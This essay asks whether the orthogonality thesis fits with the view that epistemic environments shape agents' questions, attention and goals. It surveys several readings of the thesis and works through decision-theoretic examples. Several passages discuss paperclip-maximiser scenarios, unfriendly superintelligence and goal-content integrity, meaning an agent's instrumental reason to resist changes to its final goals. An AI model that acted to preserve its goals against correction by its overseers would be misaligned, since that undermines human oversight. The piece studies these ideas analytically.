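# Is the orthogonality thesis compatible with an epistemic environment that shapes agents' goals and attention?

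## The two claims and why they seem to conflict

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a possible mind, especially an artificial one, can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard form. The thesis is now a common premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, because it implies that a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The second claim comes from philosophers of knowledge, who argue that an agent's epistemic environment, which includes the information within its reach, the questions other people ask it and the concepts in circulation, shapes what the agent asks, attends to and does. Some would add that it also shapes what the agent wants. Each claim is easy to believe on its own, but it is harder to see whether both can be true, because the thesis seems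 to make an agent's goals independent of whatever it comes to know.

Two people reason equally well, and both want to stay alive for its own sake. One is on a desert island with no phone reception, and the other is on a university campus with a smartphone. Each wonders whether boiling makes sea water drinkable. The student looks it up, learns that boiling leaves the salt behind, and walks to a tap. The castaway has nobody to ask, so she has to decide whether the experiment is worth the firewood. Soon she is asking questions that would never occur to the student, such as how to catch the steam and where rain collects. *Environmental epistemology* (Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks, 2024), the source of the two settings, uses them to make the smaller point that the right way to settle a question depends on where one is. The case also shows that two equally intelligent people with the same final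 goal can have different questions and plans within an hour.

### Intelligence and goals

"Intelligence" has a narrow sense in this debate. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. He distinguishes it from "rationality", which some philosophers define so that having unreasonable ends is itself a failure of reason. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, which is enough for intelligence in the narrow sense. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act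 on them, an agent might plan impeccably while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis may seem true only because of how it defines intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page last updated in 2025, gives the practical answer that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (structures that capture the output of a whole star) has the same power over the world whether or not philosophers call it intelligent or its ends reasonable. This seems right, and it shows why the narrow sense is the useful one for predicting what an agent will do. It does not show that an agent can in fact plan well without having good ends.

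A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), illustrates the difference with a gun. Someone who holds a gun to your head can make you do almost anything, and you will attend to the smallest details of the task. Your final goal is not to get shot, and your instrumental goals have become whatever the gunman wants them to be. Armstrong remarks that the gun has not changed how intelligent you are. The gunman is also an extreme example of how an environment can change everything an agent was planning to do without changing its final goal.

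### Three statements of the thesis

Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The thesis is that agents can vary freely along both axes. Bostrom words this cautiously, saying that any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with any final goal, "more or less". He presents this as a claim about logical possibility, which leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal in practice. As exceptions, he notes that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complex motivations, and that a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

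Bostrom repeated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) notes that Bostrom's earlier paper calls these constraints "weak" but the book does not. It also argues that large ranges of possible goals are incompatible with large ranges of possible intelligence, and that many other goals could not last because logic and physics make them self-undermining. Strictly speaking, it concludes, these exceptions defeat the thesis. That conclusion is too strong for the goals that people actually worry about. Making as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a bizarre goal, takes little memory to represent and does not undermine itself. Still, the phrase "more or less any" needs a more precise definition.

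Bostrom supports the thesis with David Hume's view that people never act on beliefs alone but also need a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new motive. The objection that great intelligence brings certain beliefs, which in turn bring certain motives, would then fail. But Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, might be highly intelligent without ever forming them, or might have a constitution so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human belief and desire.

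Armstrong concedes that the thesis, taken literally, is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient"), and others are so complicated that the agent could not function, as when it needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. He excludes both kinds. He also does not argue that intelligence and goals vary freely in any "dynamical sense", that is, as an agent changes over time. He claims only that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could actually build, he makes an even weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the final goal.

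Armstrong's main argument is a list of what a critic of the thesis must believe. If no efficient agent could have some goal G, then a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. So would a society that tried to achieve G itself. Neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor any evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent. Armstrong admits that these claims all follow from the initial denial, so the list shows how much a critic must accept but isn't independent evidence for the thesis. Still, by including the claim about environmental pressure, Armstrong, who defends the thesis, counts such pressure among the ways an agent could come by its goals.

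Armstrong also appeals to idealised designs. The best known is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward. Up to a finite constant, no other agent does better. No computer could run AIXI, but the design works with any reward signal, so it could pursue any goal whose achievement we can measure. A more practical argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. If a human-level agent with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, the two together would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible only with certain goals must therefore hold that nobody could build an oracle.

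Yudkowsky distinguishes two strengths of the thesis. According to the weak form, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need be no more complicated, inefficient or twisted than the goal itself requires. To illustrate the strong form, he supposes that rich aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and to do the necessary science along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who do it for the money. The strong form would be false if, say, an agent had to be slightly defective to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, or if it were unusually hard for an agent to make sure that it keeps wanting them.

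One of Yudkowsky's arguments relies on the size of the space of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky rightly calls this argument "exceptionally generic". A longer and partly unfinished copy of his page, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, raises the objection that the same reasoning would also yield minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they would probably be weak or hampered in other ways, and a sceptic can suppose the same about minds that want paperclips. So the size of the space supports at most a very weak version of the orthogonality thesis.

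The argument relies more on the difference between facts and preferences. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a purely factual question, and an agent can answer it without first deciding whether paperclips are worth having. Yudkowsky adds that there are exact formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that optimise any goal they are given, and that nobody has given a reason why only the benevolent ones should have practical counterparts. But the formulas leave open whether realistic agents could also pursue any goal. According to Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives some significant probability to the possibility that only certain goals can stay stable in powerful agents with limited resources, perhaps only goals about the agent's own sensory data.

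Yudkowsky claims only that *at least one* possible agent has the intelligence and the goal in question, not that the thesis holds for every architecture or way of constructing agents. His example of an exception is a computable relative of AIXI, which can only care about its sensory input, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to make it care about creating diamonds in the world. This limits AIXI as evidence for the thesis, since being able to choose any reward signal is not the same as being able to choose any goal. Arbital also allows that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent.

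### The epistemic environment

Amico-Korby and colleagues propose a branch of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, that would study environments. One part would examine how environments affect belief, inquiry and understanding, and only this part bears on the orthogonality thesis. The other would ask what makes an environment good or bad for the people who think in it. They want to be able to criticise a social media platform for spreading misinformation without accusing the platform or any of its users of being irrational.

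They describe an epistemic environment as the setting in which agents engage in activities such as inquiring and forming beliefs. Five features determine its character: the objects in it, how those objects are arranged, the norms that govern it, its social conventions, and the other agents present. A café and a lecture hall might contain the same chairs, but in the café the chairs face each other and people talk. A patient tells a psychiatrist what he would not tell a tabloid journalist in a similar room, because a norm of confidentiality governs only the conversation with the psychiatrist. Concepts also belong on the list. They cite Miranda Fricker's work on people who lived where the concept of sexual harassment was not in common use, and who therefore had trouble describing, or even understanding, what had happened to them. For comparison with the orthogonality thesis, an agent's epistemic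 environment can be defined more briefly as the information, sources, questions, concepts and other agents that affect what it can come to believe.

### Four levels of influence

The claim that this environment shapes agents covers influences of very different depth, on questions, on attention, on actions and on final goals.

An epistemic environment's least controversial influence is on which questions agents consider. Amico-Korby and colleagues observe that someone at a swimming pool may invent a new dive, while someone at a skatepark is unlikely to think much about dives.

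An environment can also change what an agent dwells on while leaving its information almost unchanged. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Philipp Koralus (2025) imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from a delivery service. Left alone, he would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice after long reflection. But when the screen displays a large sign for the most popular dish of the day, he worries about missing out and orders that dish instead, even though the restaurants and his views about food haven't changed.

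By this point the influence has reached his actions, since he eats a different dinner. Koralus also gives the example of a person who simply takes what is in the fridge, and so eats differently depending on whether it is stocked with care or full of cake and champagne. The general size of such effects is uncertain. Koralus warns that reliable framing effects are hard to find, that some of them shrink with experience, and that some researchers see no evidence for "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented) after correcting for publication bias. But the environment claim does not depend on nudges. The castaway and the student act differently because they have different information, and nobody doubts that information changes what people do.

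None of this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in response to new information. A paperclip maximiser that learns of a new source of wire will ask new questions and make new plans, but it will stay in the same place on Bostrom's graph. Similarly, Koralus regards the popular dish as a mistake by his own standards, which he could hardly do if the sign had replaced them.

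Influence on final goals is different, because it would move the agent to another point on the graph. There is some reason to think this happens, at least in people. Koralus holds that people partly discover their values by making decisions, and he worries that AI systems that help with very many decisions could shape the criteria by which people judge their choices. (It is open to dispute whether those criteria are final goals or only beliefs about how to reach them.) Armstrong gives a more direct example, almost in passing. He remarks that an agent at all like a human, if forced to serve someone else's goals under threat, would soon adopt those goals as its own, as hostages with Stockholm syndrome do. The environment would then have turned an instrumental goal into a final one.

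*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that the two claims cannot both be true. It reads the thesis as an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and rejects it, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this account, one history produced both the intelligence and the values, so it is a mistake to treat them as independent. The point about organisms is probably sound, and Bostrom would not deny it. He expects an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, to have motives related to food, injury and offspring, but he claims that an artificial mind need not share that history. The two sides disagree about how much the origins of existing minds reveal about what other minds are possible.

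The orthogonality thesis relates goals to intelligence, while the environment claim relates goals to surroundings. They contradict each other only if the two relations are linked, for instance if the information that makes an agent more capable also changes what it wants. A defender of the thesis will doubt this link, and may add that a capable agent has reason to protect its final goals from change. A critic will answer that agents only become capable in some environment, so the link is there from the beginning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) leaves room for both positions. It claims that there is no "intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, and that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goals. A relationship that runs through the environment might not count as intrinsic. Whether it would still contradict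 the thesis depends on what "independent" means, and the word has at least five readings.

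## What "independent" can mean

Two 2026 papers describe the orthogonality thesis as a claim of independence but mean different things by the word. According to *Architectural Wisdom*, the thesis is that intelligence and final goals are logically independent, so a system of any intelligence can have any final goal "without contradiction". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects an "absolute separation" between intelligence and goals, and therefore calls stories about paperclip maximisers highly unrealistic.

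Two properties are logically independent if having one neither guarantees nor rules out having the other. Being tall and being fluent in French are logically independent, and would remain so even if every tall person alive spoke French. Similarly, facts about how existing minds arose may count against a separation of intelligence and goals in the world without affecting their logical independence. Some of the five readings below concern what is possible and others what is actual, and the placement of "every" and "some" greatly affects what each reading claims.

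### Five readings

On the possibility reading, which is the most modest, nearly every combination of an intelligence level and a final goal exists in some possible agent. One example establishes that a given combination is possible, and no survey of actual agents could refute the claim. A critic would have to show that a wide range of combinations is impossible. Armstrong distinguishes two positions a critic might take about superintelligent systems that people could design. "Incompleteness" is the view that no such system could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" is the much stronger view that all of them would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of current human motivations. Incompleteness would be enough to defeat the thesis, although people usually argue about convergence.

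Environmental influence does not establish either position. An agent that its environment makes both clever and devoted to paperclips shows that the combination is possible, and the combination may still occur elsewhere if another environment turns every agent away from paperclips. The answer is less clear if "possible" means "possible for people to build". Armstrong treats this as a separate question, and claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people can build. If people could train agents only in a certain type of environment, the influence of those environments would limit which agents people could build.

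The no-added-difficulty reading, Yudkowsky's strong form, adds that for every goal an agent could feasibly pursue, there is a possible agent that has the goal and whose thinking is no harder than the pursuit requires. Some goals are infeasible to begin with. Nobody would know how to make a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe equal zero, even if offered a fortune, so the failure of an agent that wanted this for its own sake would not count against the claim. An objection would have to identify some extra difficulty that comes from having the goal.

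In a discussion beneath his page, Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could think with about 95% of the efficiency of any other agent with the same resources, and have roughly equal technology. Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated, and he thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high on either standard. He suggested that the thesis could fail if a system's goals have to be reflected in its workings down to a fairly low level of organisation, because an agent with a complicated goal would then always have slightly more work to do. He did not think that this would matter much in practice. In his toy model of a contest between two projects, where productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

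Whether environmental influence could refute this reading depends on how the influence works. In Yudkowsky's comparison, one agent makes paperclips for money and another wants them for their own sake. They live in the same world, so a shortage of wire hurts them equally. But an environment might keep drawing agents away from wanting paperclips. The second agent would then have to spend effort resisting, while the first would not. If every environment in which an agent could become intelligent had this effect, the reading would be false, but a single such environment would not be enough to refute it.

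This reading is easy to confuse with a still stronger one. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The first does not imply the second, because each goal might require a different design. A defender of Bostrom's thesis needs only orthogonality in design.

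On the statistical reading, among the agents that actually exist, the share with any given final goal g is the same at every intelligence level i, so P(g | i) = P(g). Any correlation between intelligence and goals refutes this, whatever its cause. Environmental influence therefore refutes it whenever the same surroundings affect both traits and nothing cancels the effect. Strict independence is hard to believe anyway, since an agent can't really want to find large prime numbers if it lacks the concept of a prime.

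On the developmental reading, any agent would keep each of its final goals if it became more intelligent or better informed and nothing else about it changed. One clear case of learning that alters a final goal refutes the strict version, and a general tendency of this kind would refute any version worth defending. Whether an influence counts as a counterexample depends on how it works. A library counts if it changes its readers' final goals by informing them. The threat that turns a hostage to his captors' cause works through fear and makes him no more intelligent, so it doesn't count.

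Finally, on the all-environments reading, nearly every pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in every environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish this from the weaker claim that for nearly every pair there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The weaker claim is close to the possibility reading, since any agent has to exist somewhere. The all-environments reading is much easier to refute, because one environment that excludes a wide range of pairs is enough. An environment's influence on agents could therefore refute it, but only by excluding such pairs, not just by making them rare.

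### Two hundred agents

An artificial example shows how the readings differ. Suppose 100 agents live in a rich environment, with good sources and demanding questions, and 100 live in a poor one. In the rich environment, 80% of the agents are highly intelligent and 70% have a final goal, A. In the poor environment, the figures are 20% and 30%. Within each environment, the two traits are independent. In the rich one, for instance, 70% of the 80 highly intelligent agents have goal A, and so do 70% of the other 20. This gives the following numbers of agents.

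| Environment | Highly intelligent, goal A | Highly intelligent, other goal | Less intelligent, goal A | Less intelligent, other goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Poor | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 |
| Both | 62 | 38 | 38 | 62 |

Intelligence and goals are not statistically independent among these 200 agents, because 62% of the 100 highly intelligent agents have goal A, compared with 38% of the other 100. Someone who picks an agent at random and learns only that it is highly intelligent should raise the probability that it has goal A from 50% to 62%.

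Yet intelligence has no effect on goals in this example. The environment causes both, and once we know which environment an agent comes from, we learn nothing more about its goal by testing its intelligence. If a surgeon made the 20 less intelligent agents in the rich environment highly intelligent without changing anything else, 14 of them would still have goal A.

Every combination still occurs in both environments, though the rarest has only six examples in each. The possibility reading therefore stands, and the all-environments reading has no counterexample here. The numbers don't measure whether one goal is harder to hold than the other, so they don't test the no-added-difficulty reading.

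The developmental reading is harder to assess because the same table could arise in two ways. The rich environment might make its agents intelligent through good teaching, and give them goal A because they imitate their neighbours. In that case, giving an agent more information would not change its goal, and the reading would be true. Alternatively, the information available in the rich environment might itself lead many agents to adopt goal A, and the reading would be false. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention, such as giving agents in the poor environment the same information without the same neighbours.

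*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes a shared history that would be a common cause of this kind. This history is a good argument against the statistical reading, at least for evolved creatures, but it does not rule out any combination of intelligence and goals.

### The admitted exceptions

Defenders of the thesis accept that some combinations of intelligence and goals are missing. Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, sees a problem in combining the word "orthogonality" with the phrase "more or less", because orthogonal axes suggest a graph on which every point is possible. But a simple intelligence can have only simple goals, and the range of possible goals grows as the intelligence becomes more complex. On Cannon's chart, the possible and impossible combinations therefore fill regions of the same size and shape. Even the possible region may have gaps. Human intelligence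 is more complex than a butterfly's, but it may be unable to have some of the goals a butterfly is built for.

"More or less" is a large concession if half of the graph is empty, though how much is empty depends on how one measures the complexity of a goal, and there is no agreed measure. The empty half represents simple minds with elaborate goals, which nobody worries about. The combination that matters for arguments about danger is a powerful mind with a simple goal, which Cannon still allows. He calls his weaker hypothesis "momentous" and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have goals compatible with human ones.

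The concession is a bigger problem for the statistical reading. If very simple minds cannot have very complicated goals, but some other minds do, then we can infer from an agent's very complicated goal that its mind is not very simple. Intelligence and goals are then correlated even if environments have no influence. Bostrom grants the premise, so he cannot consistently hold that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. This is some evidence that he never meant to claim that they are.

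The best-known exception is the final goal of being stupid. A highly intelligent agent that has just acquired this goal still combines the two, so the possibility reading survives if it only concerns agents at an instant. If the agent can modify itself, the combination will not last. An agent that cannot alter its own mind might remain brilliant and frustrated indefinitely. This is not a counterexample to the developmental reading, which concerns how intelligence influences goals, because here the goal changes the agent's intelligence and stays the same itself. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent with such a goal could have become intelligent in the first place.

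Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. This goal conflicts with intelligence only because of what those people prefer. If they preferred a more capable agent, the same goal would give it a reason to become more capable. So at least one of the standard exceptions depends on the agent's surroundings, which suggests that the all-environments reading needs more exceptions than the possibility reading does.

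Armstrong includes goals that nobody could achieve. He calls disproving a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have, and says the agent will soon realise that it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent. Yudkowsky likewise acknowledges that no amount of money would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But he excludes goals that specify the agent's reasons as well as the result, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

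Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. To gain others' trust, it might come to value keeping its promises for its own sake, in a way they can verify. Others might have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate. It might already want to become, for example, a more compassionate agent. Or storing part of its goal might take more resources than that part is likely to be worth. Without such reasons, he argues, an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, because it is more likely to achieve them later if it still has them. The exceptions limit the developmental reading, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that it would gain by changing its goals. For example, a simple agent that did not realise others could read its goals would leave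 them as they were.

With so many exceptions, the thesis risks becoming true by definition. A commenter beneath Yudkowsky's page raises this worry using circular preferences, where an agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Defenders usually say that these do not count as goals. But if "any goal" just means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is trivial, and the interesting question is which goals those are. A reply in the same discussion is that arguments relying on the thesis still work if one considers only agents without circular preferences. Those agents should still include a possible friendly agent and a possible paperclip maximiser. This seems a fair answer as long as a defender names the exceptions in advance and does not add more whenever a new impossibility turns up.

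### The charge of equivocation

The same commenter complains that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless, then draw conclusions from a version that would be useful but is implausible. Cooper (2022) develops this complaint at length in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accusing people who worry about AI of a motte-and-bailey argument. In such an argument, someone makes a strong claim and, when challenged, retreats to a weaker one that is easier to defend.

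In Cooper's version, the motte is the claim that high intelligence could in theory go with almost any motivation, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. There are two baileys. The inner one is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, which Cooper finds plausible but in need of separate evidence. The outer one is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, from which people conclude that AI systems are extremely unlikely to share human goals. Cooper says the arguments for the motte show almost nothing about either bailey. Even if nearly every combination of intelligence and motivation is possible, the superintelligent systems people actually build could have much the same motivations, because most developers want them to be friendly.

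Even the statistical reading of the orthogonality thesis does not imply that disaster is nearly certain. It implies that goals have the same distribution at every level of intelligence, but does not specify that distribution. If 99 in every 100 agents were kind at each level of intelligence, the statistical reading would be true, and the next superintelligence would very probably be kind. Pessimists argue that there are vastly many possible motivations, that humanity could live with only a tiny fraction of them, and that a superintelligence picked at random would almost certainly fall outside that fraction. This argument needs a further premise, that goals are spread roughly evenly over the whole space of possible motivations. An argument about which agents are possible cannot establish this premise.

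Cooper has a little evidence that people misunderstand the thesis. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose an option about theoretical possibility, although an early comment may have influenced them. The samples are far too small to show how common the misunderstanding is. The word "orthogonal" probably adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated".

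Defenders reply that the thesis has only ever been about which agents are possible, not which are likely. Most of the published wording supports this reading, but some of it does not.

Bostrom's paper uses the words "in principle" and "logically possible", and it also discusses how to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, he says, one can expect it to have the goals they intended. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motivations. So he doesn't seem to think that the goals of intelligent machines are random. But he also refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", and the 2014 book, as *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* quotes it, presents independence as "the basic point". A reader who knows some statistics could understandably take this to mean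 statistical independence. Bostrom adds that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi than one with human values. This claim is about likelihood, and as Cooper points out, it amounts to a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply it, so it needs its own defence.

Armstrong begins with the morals of famous scientists. Darwin was humanitarian, Edison was commercially belligerent and Newton was vindictive, which he takes as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently "to some extent". The list shows that great ability is compatible with very different characters, which is all the possibility reading requires. Showing that the two are uncorrelated would require a comparison with everyone else. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" concerns the goals that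 an agent "could have", which suggests a claim about possibility, though Cooper thinks the phrase reads most naturally as a claim about likelihood. Armstrong's discussion of practice also supports the possibility reading. He expects a particular team to build the first advanced systems, using methods aimed at a narrow range of goals. For such a team, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals, which is about as modest a claim as the thesis's defenders say it is.

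Yudkowsky calls the thesis a statement about computer science, which implies nothing about whether anyone would want to build a paperclip maximiser. He cares about it as a premise for two further claims, that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead. The first claim fits the possibility reading. The second is more ambiguous. It could mean only that some failed attempts would stay bad, which the possibility reading makes plausible. But if it is a prediction about the system people build, it requires that system to keep its bad goals while it becomes more intelligent and learns more about the world. That is an instance of the developmental reading, which the existence of some possible unkind agent does not establish. Cooper's charge seems more justified here than in the definitions.

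Some more recent statements take care to distinguish what is possible in principle from what happens in practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* names orthogonality as one of three sources of lethal danger, but claims only that it holds "in principle" and for compact goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes two separate claims. The first is that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any final goal. The second is that, in practice, systems built with current methods can end up with an enormously wide variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. This practical claim is the one that should worry people, and it is about training. Because the text and feedback that a system learns from are part of its epistemic environment, evidence for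 this claim has to come from how such environments affect goals.

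## First view: the environment changes means and leaves final goals alone

The simplest way to accept both claims is to hold that they concern different parts of an agent. The environment affects what the agent believes, and therefore what it asks, attends to and does, but not its final goal. This view rejects only the strongest form of the environment claim, that the environment changes final goals too.

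Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, already has this structure. An agent gives every possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. It then scores each action by averaging the utilities of the outcomes that might follow, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, e) × U(o)

Here e is the agent's evidence, and P(o | a, e) is how likely it thinks outcome o is if it takes action a. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Its epistemic environment supplies the evidence, so the environment can change any of the probabilities. It can also change which actions the agent thinks of. The final goal enters only through U, which does not depend on e.

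In this formula, any U can go with any P, and learning changes only P, so becoming better informed never changes the agent's final goals. Both the possibility reading and the developmental reading of the thesis are therefore true of such an agent. But the formula assumes a fixed U and does not prove that real agents have one.

### What a question is worth

Probabilities and utilities also determine which questions are worth asking. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own goals, if it learns an answer before it acts:

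VOI = Σ_q P(q | e) × max_a EU(a | q) − max_a EU(a)

The sum over possible answers q is the score the agent expects if it hears the answer and then picks the best action. The last term is the score of the best action without the answer. As Bostrom notes, information therefore never has negative value, and it has no value if it will never affect a decision. An agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

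Suppose a paperclip maker has to choose between two sites. Site 1 yields 100 clips for certain, and site 2 yields either 300 or nothing. In one environment the agent's sources put the chance of 300 at 0.3, and in another at 0.95.

| | Chance of 300 is 0.3 | Chance of 300 is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clips from site 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected clips from site 2 | 90 | 285 |
| Choice without asking | Site 1 | Site 2 |
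| Expected clips if it learns the answer first | 160 | 290 |
| Value of the answer | 60 | 5 |

The 160 in the first column comes from a 0.3 chance of learning that site 2 is rich and making 300 clips there, plus a 0.7 chance of learning that it is empty and making 100 at site 1. If asking reduces output by the equivalent of 10 clips, the agent should ask in the first environment but not in the second. Its default action also differs between the two, although its goal is the same. In general, it should ask whenever the chance that site 2 is rich is between 5% and 90%.

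An agent that is indifferent to clips gains nothing from the question, because every outcome has the same utility for it. So goals also affect attention, but attention can be poor evidence of what an agent wants. If an agent wants as few clips as possible but has to work one of the two sites, the answer is worth as much to it as to an agent that wants as many as possible: 60 in the first environment and 5 in the second. The two agents would use the answer in opposite ways.

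An agent's environment also affects which abilities are worth having. Bostrom points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. His extreme case is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. The value of consistent beliefs also depends on the environment. If an agent's beliefs violate the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that does not expect to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to make its beliefs consistent.

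Bostrom acknowledges that the formula for the value of information is idealised. It assumes that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake, and that other agents cannot see what it knows. The second assumption matters because, for example, a witness may be safer if the robbers know that she never saw their faces. Expected utility theory can handle both exceptions. Other people's reactions to what an agent learns are consequences of seeking the information, so the probabilities should include them. When the agent cares about learning itself, what it learns is part of the outcome and affects the utilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats caring about learning as a second kind of preference, about what the agent learns rather than what the world does.

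### Limited attention

The paperclip maker only decides whether to ask its question, but real agents also decide what to look at and how closely. In the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, an agent directs its limited attention where it expects the greatest benefit. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, applies the theory to choices among a fixed list of options.

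Their agent begins with beliefs about what each option might pay. It can then investigate in any way it likes, as long as it pays for the uncertainty it removes. The theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of the possible states, and which is higher when more states are about equally likely. The cost of an investigation is the expected fall in entropy times a price, λ. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, this cost is proportional to the number of questions it expects to need. The agent maximises its expected payoff minus the cost. Matějka and McKay prove that, if the options really have payoffs v₁, v₂ and so on, it will choose option i with probability

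wᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ wⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

where wᵢ is the probability of choosing option i before the investigation begins. The weights depend on the agent's prior beliefs and on the price of information. If information is free, the agent always picks the best option. As the price rises, the true payoffs matter less and the prior beliefs matter more.

In one of their examples, a traveller chooses between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. The train has a known payoff of 1/2. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0. If the traveller knows that exactly one bus is fast, she never takes the train and spends all her attention on finding out which bus it is. If she knows that the buses are always equally fast, she can ignore one of them. For some correlations in between, she ignores the train even though it might turn out to be the best choice. She values a fast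 journey equally in every case, and only her beliefs about how the buses' speeds are related change.

Another example shows how easily such changes could be mistaken for changes of taste. An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1/2 and a risky one worth either 1 or nothing. If it is confident enough that the risky option will pay nothing (about 73%, by their equations, when λ is 0.5), it gathers no information and always chooses the safe one. Now someone adds a third option, which brings a large gain if the risky option would pay nothing and a large loss if it would pay 1. The higher stakes make it worthwhile to investigate. Sometimes the agent discovers that the risky option would pay 1 and chooses it, which it never did before. The new option only gave it a reason to investigate, but an observer might think the agent had acquired a taste for risk.

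Rational inattention takes the payoffs as given, however, so it cannot settle whether attention also helps to form preferences, as the second view holds.

### Curiosity as a means

An agent of this kind seeks answers only for their use, which might seem to be a handicap. People often study things out of curiosity, long before anyone knows what the results are good for. An agent that cared only about paperclips might take no interest in electromagnetism and fall behind more curious rivals. The no-added-difficulty reading would then be false, because wanting paperclips for their own sake would make an agent worse at getting them.

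Yudkowsky replies that anyone who raises this objection claims to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does, which is to do some basic science first. If the agent is at least as good as the critic at estimating how many paperclips each policy would produce, it will know this too. It will study electromagnetism for now without valuing science for its own sake.

The reply works even if the agent can't foresee particular discoveries, because the agent could notice that basic research has often been useful and set aside resources for it. But the agent still has to judge roughly how much research is worth doing and in which areas. An agent with limited computing power might do better with a built-in taste for novelty. This objection from bounded rationality belongs to the fourth view.

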